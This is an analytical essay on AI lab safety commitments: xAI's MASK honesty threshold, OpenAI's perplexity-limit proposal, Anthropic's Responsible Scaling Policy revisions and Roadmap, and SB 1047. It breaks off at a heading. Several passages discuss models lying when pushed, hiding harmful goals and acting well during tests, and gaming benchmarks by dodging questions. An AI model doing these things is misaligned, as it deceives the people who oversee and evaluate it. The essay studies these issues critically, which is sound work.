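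Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed the test in *The MASK Benchmark* to separate honesty from accuracy. A model that believes something false is inaccurate, but it lies only if it contradicts its own belief to mislead someone. The testers first give the model a reason to misstate a fact. In one example, it plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a potential visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers then ask the same question neutrally three times and add two related questions to check that the answers are consistent. A second language model identifies the claim in each answer, and software compares the claim made under pressure with the neutral one. The answer counts as a lie if the two conflict, but not if the model dodges the question or has no stable belief.

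This scoring rule makes xAI's limit looser than it sounds. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, and it lies on 45, dodges or has no clear belief on 40, and answers 15 honestly. Its dishonesty rate is 45%, which is within xAI's limit, so xAI could deploy it.

Other models' scores also suggest that the limit was lax. Eight of the ten well-known models that Ren and colleagues listed in March 2025 lied less than half the time. By September, the best models on Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard lied in 4% to 5% of cases, so an outsider could ask why xAI tolerated roughly ten times as many lies. xAI didn't explain why it had chosen one half. The limit would still have ruled out xAI's older model Grok 2, which had lied in 63% of cases.

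*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, also called 50% far too high, but objected more strongly to the choice of test. MASK measures whether a model will say something false when its instructions push it to. Many safety researchers worry about a model that hides harmful goals of its own. Such a model has good reason to behave well during tests so that its developer will trust it, and its dishonesty rate could be close to zero. An honest model could also pursue something harmful. If the critic is right, cutting the limit from 50% to 5% would do little to reduce these risks.

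xAI had partly conceded this. It warned in the same framework that a model that recognises a test "may change its behavior". Ren and colleagues had also deliberately limited MASK to explicit falsehoods, so it can't detect a model that misleads people by leaving things out, which is an obvious way to hide a plan.

MASK has one advantage over many safety tests, in that a company can't expect to pass it just by building a bigger model. Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training, while honesty tended to fall. MASK may be a good measure of whether a chatbot will lie on request, and the critic mainly objects to what xAI used it for.

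xAI's defence of Grok Code Fast 1 raised a similar doubt about the test. By arguing that a high score didn't matter for a coding model, the company implied that MASK says little about the danger from such models. That may be true, but xAI hadn't written any such exception into its limit.

The August framework set a second numerical limit, under which xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in twenty "restricted queries" about biology and chemistry. Stelling and colleagues found no measurable standard for misuse safeguards in any framework, though this rule comes close to one. The AI Lab Watch critic pointed out that xAI hadn't specified whether the rate had to hold against jailbreaks. An attacker who finds one jailbreak that always works can keep using it, even if the model's average answer rate is low. Even without such a jailbreak, if each attempt at a question independently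 had a 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried fourteen times would have a slightly better than even chance of getting an answer. Critics could say little about the queries themselves because xAI kept them in an internal benchmark.

Outsiders can make this kind of objection even when a threshold has no number. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute criticised Meta's trigger for safeguards as "set too high". According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. Read literally, this condition would not cover either of two companies' models if both could help with the same attack.

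### Four versions of xAI's framework

| Version | Limit on MASK | Limits for misuse |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | "X%", with 50% as an example | "X%" on six benchmarks, each with an example |
| August 2025 | Below 1 in 2 | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries |
| December 2025 | Below 1 in 2 | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries |
| June 2026 | None | None |

In the February draft, xAI printed scores for human experts or existing models beside its example limits. Existing models had already scored above four of the six limits for misuse. On a test of practical virology, for instance, the example limit was 15%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% and the best model scored 35.4%. It was unclear whether the limits applied to what a model knows, in which case leading models already exceeded most of them, or to what it tells users with its safeguards on,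 in which case a model could pass by refusing to answer. Anyone could notice the problem because xAI had put the numbers side by side.

By August, xAI had removed the six benchmark limits. The AI Lab Watch critic called this the biggest difference between the two versions, and noted that Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, scored well above the draft's examples on cybersecurity. But xAI had never promised to hold Grok 4 to those limits. The draft covered only "future models not currently in development", and xAI later reported that it had begun training Grok 4 in about September 2024, five months before the draft. By August, xAI was also relying on safeguards for biology and chemistry, so it no longer needed to show that the model lacked dangerous knowledge.

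Stelling and colleagues noticed that xAI's draft had promised that external testers would attack its safeguards, but in August the company said only that it might give such testers unredacted versions of its publications. Losing that promise may matter more than the missing numbers, since a skilled attacker can try methods that a fixed list of questions leaves out.

In December, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) renamed the document and declared that it complied with the law. The company kept the MASK sentence word for word, almost four months after the AI Lab Watch post. It also repeated its August plan to add thresholds on other benchmarks, but hadn't added any.

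xAI's (2026) framework, which took effect on 30 June, mentions neither MASK nor any numerical limit on a model's behaviour. It says xAI "will only proceed" with a model if it determines that the risks are "acceptable". That wording is firm, but the framework doesn't specify what would be unacceptable, and it refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" without setting them out. If xAI released another model that lied 71.9% of the time on MASK, a critic could no longer show that the model had exceeded a limit xAI had set.

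There is a reasonable case for the change, since xAI now promises an overall judgement on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are, which could account for dangers that MASK misses. The company also added manipulation to the risks it assesses and promised a full assessment at least once a year. xAI gave no reason for removing the numbers, but it took much of the new vocabulary from the EU's Code of Practice, so regulation may explain the rewrite better than criticism does.

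### Perplexity as a limit

In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers across the industry agree to limit how capable their models become, using perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Suppose a passage continues with four word fragments, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64. The perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.8 equally likely options. A better model that gave the correct fragment a probability of 1/2 every time would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss, which is about 1.04 for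 the first model and 0.69 for the second.

OpenAI's figures cover a similarly narrow range. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) adds that models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Small differences in the score can therefore accompany large differences in ability.

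Pachocki argued that perplexity remained a reliable measure of raw capability while other benchmarks became outdated within months. Under the proposal, developers would not cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

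Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a reply on 4 December, twelve days after Pachocki's essay. He included Anthropic's loss figures and pointed out that they could not be compared with OpenAI's, because each company tests its models on its own private code. If one company's code is more repetitive, and so easier to predict, the same model will get a lower loss on it. A limit of 0.76 would then mean different things at the two companies.

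If the companies agreed on a common text and published it, a developer could train a model on it, deliberately or by accident, and the score would no longer measure how well the model predicts new text. Keeping the text secret would prevent outsiders from checking whether it is a sensible test. An independent evaluator could hold the text, though The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay included outside checks. Kaplan's reply included outside evaluators working inside the companies.

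Kaplan's other objection is harder to answer. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and then improve the model through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on loss alone would treat them as equally capable. If companies couldn't improve pretraining any further, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path". Outsiders can't check Anthropic's index, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but o1's advantage over GPT-4o in reasoning was well known, so the objection doesn't depend much on the index.

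This exchange is good evidence that precise proposals can attract substantive criticism, since Kaplan identified the measure, provided data on it and suggested what was missing. It is weaker evidence about what ordinary outsiders can do, because Kaplan had access to a frontier developer's private results.

### Six weeks of delay

On the day Altman and Brockman published their essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made two promises whose length anyone could measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

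A few days later the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*. Its median estimate was that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length.

Suppose that progress towards dangerous capabilities continued at 95% of its normal speed during the six-week delay, because Anthropic carried on with smaller experiments and other companies didn't stop at all. As a rough estimate, the world would lose only about two days of progress. The result depends on how much of the overall progress comes from one company's next training run, whether the delayed researchers do other useful work, and whether the company later catches up. People who disagree about these matters can put in different numbers and get a different answer.

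Because Amodei had given a figure, the forecasters could argue that Anthropic might keep its promise in full and still have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive.

But the forecasters' number may not be the best measure of the promise either, because Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. If Anthropic used the six weeks to fix a weakness that would have let someone steal the new model, the delay could be worth far more than two or three days. Even a much longer delay might not be worth much if its staff did nothing useful on security. Outsiders can't judge how well Anthropic used the time from the length of the delay or its effect on the date of dangerous capabilities.

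### Optimising for the metric

A precise target can also change what a company does, sometimes for the worse. The AI Lab Watch critic raised this objection to MASK, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise for it. The harder xAI trained its models to achieve a low dishonesty rate, the less meaningful that rate would be.

A developer could lower a model's dishonesty rate on MASK in several ways without making the model safer. It could train on the test's 1,000 public examples. Ren and colleagues anticipated this and kept another 500 private, to check whether a model did suspiciously well on the public ones. Scale AI uses the private examples for its leaderboard, but xAI's limit didn't specify which set counted. A developer could also train its model to dodge awkward questions. A model that dodged every question would have a dishonesty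 rate of zero without giving any honest answers. Or the developer could add an instruction not to lie, as xAI had already done in the system prompt, the standing instructions that its models receive before a user's question. This might improve the score without changing any hidden goals. Nothing in the public record shows that xAI trained its models to beat the test, and Grok Code Fast 1's score suggests that it made little effort to do so.

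Kaplan warns of a subtler version of the problem with reinforcement learning, in which developers could honestly obey the limit and still make their models more dangerous. Limits on computing power, which some laws use, have a similar weakness because developers can find ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing power. A vague promise to act "responsibly" avoids this particular problem because it doesn't set a measure that developers can train a model to score well on.

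Precise targets might also distract critics, who could argue over whether a limit should be 50% or 5%, or whose code to use for measuring perplexity, and never ask whether a company can control its models. The evidence for this is mixed. The critic of xAI began with the MASK limit but went on to the real risk, arguing that the company should assume its models might be misaligned, and should restrict and monitor them accordingly. The perplexity debate is more concerning. Kaplan's main objections were about how to measure capability, but the other half of Pachocki's proposal, how good monitoring must be before a developer may cross a limit, matters at least as much for safety.

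Defenders of precise targets can reply that a bad test is easier to correct when it is public. Pachocki's proposal got a detailed response within two weeks, and its supporters could now add a separate limit for reinforcement learning or have an independent evaluator run the tests. In its February draft, xAI invited researchers to "contribute better benchmarks". If xAI had kept its test private, nobody outside could have told it that MASK was a poor choice.

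Correction also requires a company to act on criticism. xAI could have lowered the 50% limit, counted evasive answers separately or added tests for hidden goals. It kept the limit unchanged through at least one revision, and by June 2026, ten months after xAI adopted the limit, its framework no longer had one for honesty.

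## Anthropic's policy and the public response to each version

Anthropic has published nine labelled versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, and many of the same people have read each new one. Comparing their responses is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of whether exact wording draws criticism. The test is imperfect because Anthropic's position in the industry also changed. In 2023 it was trying to catch up with OpenAI, and by early 2026 it was arguably in the lead, so people had more reason to care about its promises however it worded them.

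The table follows three parts of the policy. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current one.

| Version | Promise to pause | When rivals' conduct excuses weaker safeguards | Threshold for autonomy or AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | "We commit to pause" if safeguards fall behind | Only in an "extreme emergency" | Success on half of a list of self-copying tasks |
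| 2.0 (October 2024) | Kept | If a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Automating entry-level research, or dramatic acceleration |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Kept | As in 2.0 | The same two abilities, now as separate thresholds |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Removed | Stronger safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
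| 3.4 (July 2026) | None, but Anthropic notes that it may still pause | As in 3.0 | Replacing all its research staff, or doubling the pace of progress |

### Tasks, dates and a wider escape clause

In version 1.0, Anthropic specified the tasks, the 50% mark and a three-month limit between rounds of testing. It also wrote "we commit to pause" and promised to stop scaling up its models or delay their release if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. An early critic complained that it was still unclear when Anthropic would pause, for how long, and which safeguards would let it continue. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic plainly hadn't read the policy.

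A year later Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the listed autonomy tasks with ones it considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Some tests had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy described, equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe, and concluded that it needed "more flexibility". In version 2.0 it extended the three-month limit to six months.

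Anthropic finished the tests three days late, which hardly mattered, and said it had used the time to improve them. The techniques missing from the tests could have mattered more, but outsiders had no way to judge whether they did. The delay was the least important failure but the easiest to prove, because the policy set an exact deadline. Anthropic then relaxed that deadline.

SaferAI responded to version 2.0 by lowering Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 because the thresholds had become less exact. These ratings use a different scale from the percentages in SaferAI's later study. The same group rated both versions of the policy, which makes the ratings easier to compare, but they measure the policy's wording rather than how much criticism it attracted.

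Anthropic also widened its escape clause in version 2.0, which may have been the more important change. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer was passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The new condition was more likely to be met, since rivals with weaker safeguards are more common than reckless bad actors. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for GovAI, Williams and Freund trace this change in a footnote and conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments had become conditional in principle. Many people still treated the promise to pause as binding.

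Version 2.2 changed a single footnote. Anthropic's security standard for level 3 models had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning expert employees working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee acting alone. This made the policy clearer but less demanding. According to Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic, some staff had believed they were supposed to prevent even technical colleagues with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, while others had assumed a lower standard.

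The criticism that spring was about a different clause, Anthropic's 2023 promise to define level 4 before it trained any level 3 model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, suggested that the company had abandoned one of its earliest promises. Obsolete later added that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up PDF but hadn't highlighted it on its page of version histories. The promise was easy to check because readers only had to find out whether the definition came before the training.

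### The 2026 rewrite

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower of the policy's two AI research thresholds. A model would cross this threshold if it could "fully automate" the work of an entry-level researcher who worked only remotely. Anthropic added that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence, and that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer contained the threshold.

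Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, and Drake Thomas, another employee, recalls that staff could read early discussion of it a month before that. Their accounts are evidence against the suspicion, understandable given the timing, that Anthropic removed the threshold because a model was about to cross it. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which covered some of what the old policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

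The larger change was to the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that language and separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought every developer should do. Anthropic would keep its existing level 3 protections whatever its rivals did, but it made security strong enough to stop theft by a hostile state a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it might lower if rivals didn't match them, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

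Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments", and promised to publish regular risk reports.

The press mostly treated version 3.0 as a broken promise. TIME reported that Anthropic was dropping "the central pledge of its flagship safety policy", and said that the company had pledged in 2023 never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. This made the old promise sound more absolute than it was, since the earlier versions, which anyone could read, had always contained an escape clause. However, Anthropic had done little to correct that impression while it benefited from it.

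### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer explained if-then commitments to a wide audience, led the rewrite. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and isn't a neutral judge, but few people know more about how the old policy worked in practice.

Karnofsky says that the policy distorted Anthropic's assessment of its own models. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, perhaps for years, because it could not have built the required protections in time. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but he didn't want its staff to work under that pressure.

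Rigid rules can also encourage people to follow the letter rather than the spirit. Karnofsky thinks that the level 3 security standard led Anthropic to concentrate on a few prominent measures, such as limiting how quickly data could leave its network, which makes it harder to steal the very large files that contain a model's weights. But he worries that the company neglected the many small, dull improvements that protect against ordinary break-ins.

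Some of the targets were out of reach. The level 3 standard required Anthropic to make its models resist jailbreaks that could help with chemical or biological weapons. This was hard but possible, and Karnofsky believes the company would not have managed it without something like the policy. The higher levels seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers, and the research institute RAND considers its own highest security level impossible to achieve at present. Staff facing such a target could either try measures that were unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope that the models would not reach the threshold soon.

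Karnofsky's last argument is about the gap between failing to show that a risk is low and showing that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted its level 3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused when it could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high would find it hard to persuade anyone else to stop. Karnofsky expects it would look alarmist and its rivals would take advantage.

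Most of these are arguments against making commitments demanding, rather than against making them specific. Protection against a hostile state would be extremely expensive however precisely a company described it. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic never clearly defined its level 4 standards, so the requirements that Karnofsky found most harmful were also among the vaguest. The pressure on assessments arose because Anthropic judged its own models and stood to lose from an unwelcome result. An independent evaluator could reduce that pressure without loosening the threshold.

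His worry about letter and spirit applies to precise rules, because a company can satisfy an exact rule with measures that do little good. It may also be impossible to write a good rule years in advance. Thomas makes this point too, though he admits to something like grief for the spirit of version 1.0. He thinks precise thresholds tied to concrete safeguards turned out to be a bad way for responsible developers to set policy.

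Karnofsky's own example of success is also a problem for a general case against precision. The work on jailbreaks went well because Anthropic had publicly set a fairly definite goal that its staff could reach. He argues that embarrassment at missing such a goal provides most of the motivation, even without a threat to stop training. If so, companies still need goals definite enough for people to notice when a company misses one.

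### What the critics accepted

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was among the sharpest critics, but he agreed that Anthropic was right to abandon its old policy. He called the policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic should never have published it. Still, he argued that a company should face consequences for breaking a promise, because otherwise it could benefit from making a commitment and withdraw as soon as the commitment became burdensome. He thought that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only when its rivals did the same, it could have written that.

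Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rules. Karnofsky had complained that people treated the policy as sacred and saw any loosening as dishonourable. Mowshowitz replied that public anger was the enforcement mechanism. No regulator was going to punish Anthropic for dropping a voluntary promise, so the prospect of that anger gave the promise most of its value.

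In a follow-up post under the same title, Mowshowitz cited another commentator and used Karnofsky's argument about distorted assessments against Anthropic. He argued that if the company can't trust itself to measure a model's abilities honestly when the result might trigger a pause, voluntary self-government has failed. This is a strong reply, but it doesn't justify the old policy, because it suggests that someone else should do the measuring, which neither policy required.

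Williams and Freund began with a negative view and became more positive as they studied the text. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise to pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause instead of pausing, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the total risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer other measures. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

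Despite their approval, they expected Anthropic to become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, or board approval before it deployed models above a certain level of capability. They worried less than some others about the lost promise to pause, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely and because the escape clause had always made the promise conditional.

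A fixed threshold gives everyone a moment at which to raise the alarm. Chris Painter of METR warned that without one, danger could increase gradually and never reach a point that makes people stop and argue. The other replies mostly don't discuss this problem. Painter nevertheless liked the emphasis on transparent reporting.

### "Push the frontier"

Before Anthropic had a written policy, many people in the AI safety community understood that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, meaning roughly that it would not be the one to release the most powerful models. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him this in 2022 as a reason to worry less. Mowshowitz had the same impression and thinks that people made career decisions based on it. By early 2026, Anthropic's models were clearly at the frontier.

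Critics faced the question of whether Anthropic had ever promised not to push the frontier. Mowshowitz concedes that "maybe they didn't strictly promise" it, and that the message may have changed as people repeated it. Even with a transcript of every conversation, it would be hard to say what would break the promise, because pushing the frontier could mean releasing the best model overall, releasing the best model for one task, or making rivals hurry.

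In a discussion that Mowshowitz reproduces, someone compared the dispute over the promise about the frontier with the one over the Responsible Scaling Policy. Habryka replied that the evidence for the promise was "largely private", whereas for the policy "we have great receipts". He mainly cited Hubinger's reply to the early critic, which quoted the policy's sentence about pausing. He added that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

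Hubinger responded that he had claimed only that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Thomas thought that Habryka had taken the quotation out of context, but agreed that Anthropic and its staff, including himself, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

The written policy narrowed the dispute. Nobody denied that Anthropic had written "we commit to pause", so the two sides argued about whether a company can commit to something it is free to rewrite. In the dispute over the frontier, they couldn't agree that Anthropic had made a promise at all. The same critics were angry about both, so vagueness had not protected Anthropic from complaints, though it had made them much harder to prove.

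Thomas believes that Anthropic's talk of not pushing the frontier did more than the policy to attract recruits who worried about safety. If he is right, outsiders had the least chance of enforcing the promise that helped Anthropic's recruitment most.

A definite promise also let people test their predictions. Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would eventually force Anthropic to pause, so Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. Mowshowitz reported in April 2026 that the market's probability had fallen to about 0%. He then promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period" in a way that was "importantly costly". In November the company delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also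 stopped general releases of new advanced models. Whether this meets Mowshowitz's condition depends on what "extended" means.

### Old promises and new goals

Version 3.0 made Anthropic's policy less specific in several important places. It drew fierce criticism, much of which relied on the older text. TIME compared the new policy with the 2023 pledge, Mowshowitz quoted the escape clause of version 2, and Habryka went back to the sentence about pausing. If version 3.0 had been Anthropic's first policy, critics could still have called it weak but not accused the company of breaking its word.

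Some objections apply equally to every version of the policy. One comes from Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, who argues that Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm its chatbots do today. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports that she also thought the company was dropping a "veneer of safety".

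Thomas had expected plenty of outrage about the removed promises and very little discussion of whether the new policy was any good, and he had urged readers to "gripe about the ambiguity of the roadmaps" instead. He could name three significant complaints and predicted that nobody on X would make any of them. Mowshowitz accepted that most of the attention would go to the broken promises and thought much of it should. He wrote that if the new statements aren't commitments, "it is a lot harder to productively critique ...".

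Mowshowitz's follow-up post judged version 3.0 as a new document. That version's rule on automated research combined a fairly definite threshold, two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in one year, with a loose response. Mowshowitz worked out that the threshold meant a 100% speed-up, and asked two AI models how much the best current systems were already contributing. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated 9% and GPT-5.4 Pro about 30%, and he suspected the true figure was higher. He argued that Anthropic needed another threshold between today's level and a doubling, since a doubling might come too late.

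As the response to this threshold, Anthropic recommended that developers make a "strong argument" that they had controlled the risks. Mowshowitz asked who would decide whether an argument was strong, and answered that it would presumably be the company making it. That is a good objection, but he could have made it about almost any safety policy, and he could say much more about the number. He also criticised the practical measures Anthropic planned to take at the threshold, such as comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development. He argued that these would help against theft and misuse but would do little about a model that rapidly became more capable than the people overseeing it.

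Other readers noticed that the phrase about two years of progress was ambiguous. It could mean that AI doubled researchers' productivity or that it doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling productivity wouldn't necessarily double the pace, because researchers also depend on computing power. Within six weeks, Anthropic published version 3.1, which made clear that Anthropic meant the pace of progress and credited readers with finding the problem.

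Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) goes further and gives an example. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, effective scale increases ninefold. Doubled progress would fit two such years into one, so a company would need roughly an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase in a year to meet the definition. It also adds an alternative test, which a model meets if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic's policy became more exact on this clause after February, but the changes did not restore the lower threshold that it had removed, or the promise to pause.

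The Roadmap is unusual because Anthropic gave many of its goals dates and even tests but is not obliged to meet them. The examples below come from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of former goals, and the current Roadmap, which Anthropic (2026) updated on 19 October.

| Goal and original target date | What happened | What an outsider could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers do, for chemical and biological weapons (1 January 2027) | Anthropic declared it complete in October 2026 | Why did the reported comparison cover only biological weapons? |
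| Plan a prototype of an extremely secure research environment (15 May 2026) | Anthropic moved the date to 30 September, then reported that it had "broadly achieved" the goal | Why did it give physical security less attention? |
| Check training data and models against Claude's constitution (1 October 2026) | Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October | Did it meet the goal before retiring it? |
| Propose ways for governments to target the pace of AI development (15 January 2027) | Still open | Could Anthropic ever miss it, if it may publish an explanation instead? |

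The jailbreak goal set a definite test, which gives readers a lot to examine. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and wanted an internal method that matched or exceeded their collective ability. It compared its automated system with the best human submission in 24 cases, covering eight questions and three generations of filters. The system won 23 and tied one, and it took a day or two instead of weeks or months. A critic could still point out that beating the best entry on each question doesn't show that the system finds as many different weaknesses as hundreds of people do.

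The goal concerning Claude's constitution, the document describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave, is more open to dispute. Anthropic had planned to update the public version within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July it introduced a rule that the 90 days begin only when it deploys a model trained on the changed constitution, and called this a clarification. If training and deploying such a model took six months, the public might wait nine months to see the change instead of three.

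When Anthropic retired the goal in October, it reported that it had kept the public constitution up to date but had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely running the planned checks on training data, because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That is a sensible reason to stop if the checks were good enough to find problems. Outsiders can't tell whether they were, but they can see what Anthropic planned and what it did.

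Williams and Freund welcomed the Roadmap for this reason, but objected that Anthropic sets the goals and grades its own progress. Mowshowitz found "some good details" in it but thought even the ambitious goals weren't very ambitious. None of them examined the individual goals as closely as critics had examined the promise to pause, although all three wrote before most of the target dates.

The dispute over the word "commitment" may also discourage people from checking whether Anthropic follows its policy. Thomas described Anthropic as committed to some of its new reporting requirements. Habryka objected that the company had just put a great deal of effort into explaining that its policy didn't create commitments in the usual sense. He said that if it failed to do what it had announced, he could no longer tell anyone there that they had broken a commitment. Thomas disagreed, and said that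 people should loudly criticise Anthropic if it failed to follow its published policy. Habryka's point is hard to answer for the Roadmap. Anthropic retired the constitution goal 18 days after its target date, with part of the work undone, and a critic could say that it had missed a goal but not that it had broken a commitment.

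## Public responses to specific clauses in AI bills

Anthropic can drop one of its own safety goals without asking anybody, but a legislature writes rules for other people, who may have to pay if they break them and who can try to change the wording before it becomes law. Companies with money at stake have good reason to read a bill closely, and they can afford lawyers. They may also want to defeat the bill whatever it contains.

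California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, is a useful test because it mixed very exact clauses with very loose ones. According to a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the bill covered a new model only if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it and spent more than $100 million on the computing power. The most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth as many operations. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. For a first violation, the state could fine a developer up to 10% of what the model had cost to develop, excluding labour.

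The bill was much vaguer about safety itself. Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, similar to a frontier safety framework, that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill's only explanation of the phrase was that it did not mean full or practical certainty.

The committee supported the bill but criticised some of its wording. One objection concerned fine-tuning, which means giving an existing model further training. If another company used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model, responsibility for the result passed to that company. Below that threshold, nearly a third of the computing power needed for a covered model, the original developer remained responsible. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much fine-tuning. OpenAI said that fine-tuning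 began to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 word fragments. Leaked figures suggested that it had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion fragments, around 65 million times as many.

The committee could make this comparison because the bill gave a number, but it also found faults in clauses without numbers. One clause required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee looked the word up in a dictionary and worried that developers might only have to try not to release such a model. Another clause exempted harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. The committee pointed out that this might excuse the maker of a robot that stabbed several people, since the maker could have stabbed them about as easily with a knife and no robot.

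The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, pointed out that one exemption was unworkable. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by showing that its model would have no hazardous capabilities, but it had to show this before training the model, when there was nothing to test. The committee agreed that this made no sense and removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess the model's risks. The Chamber's criticism helped make this part of the bill stricter.

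### Five letters about SB 1047

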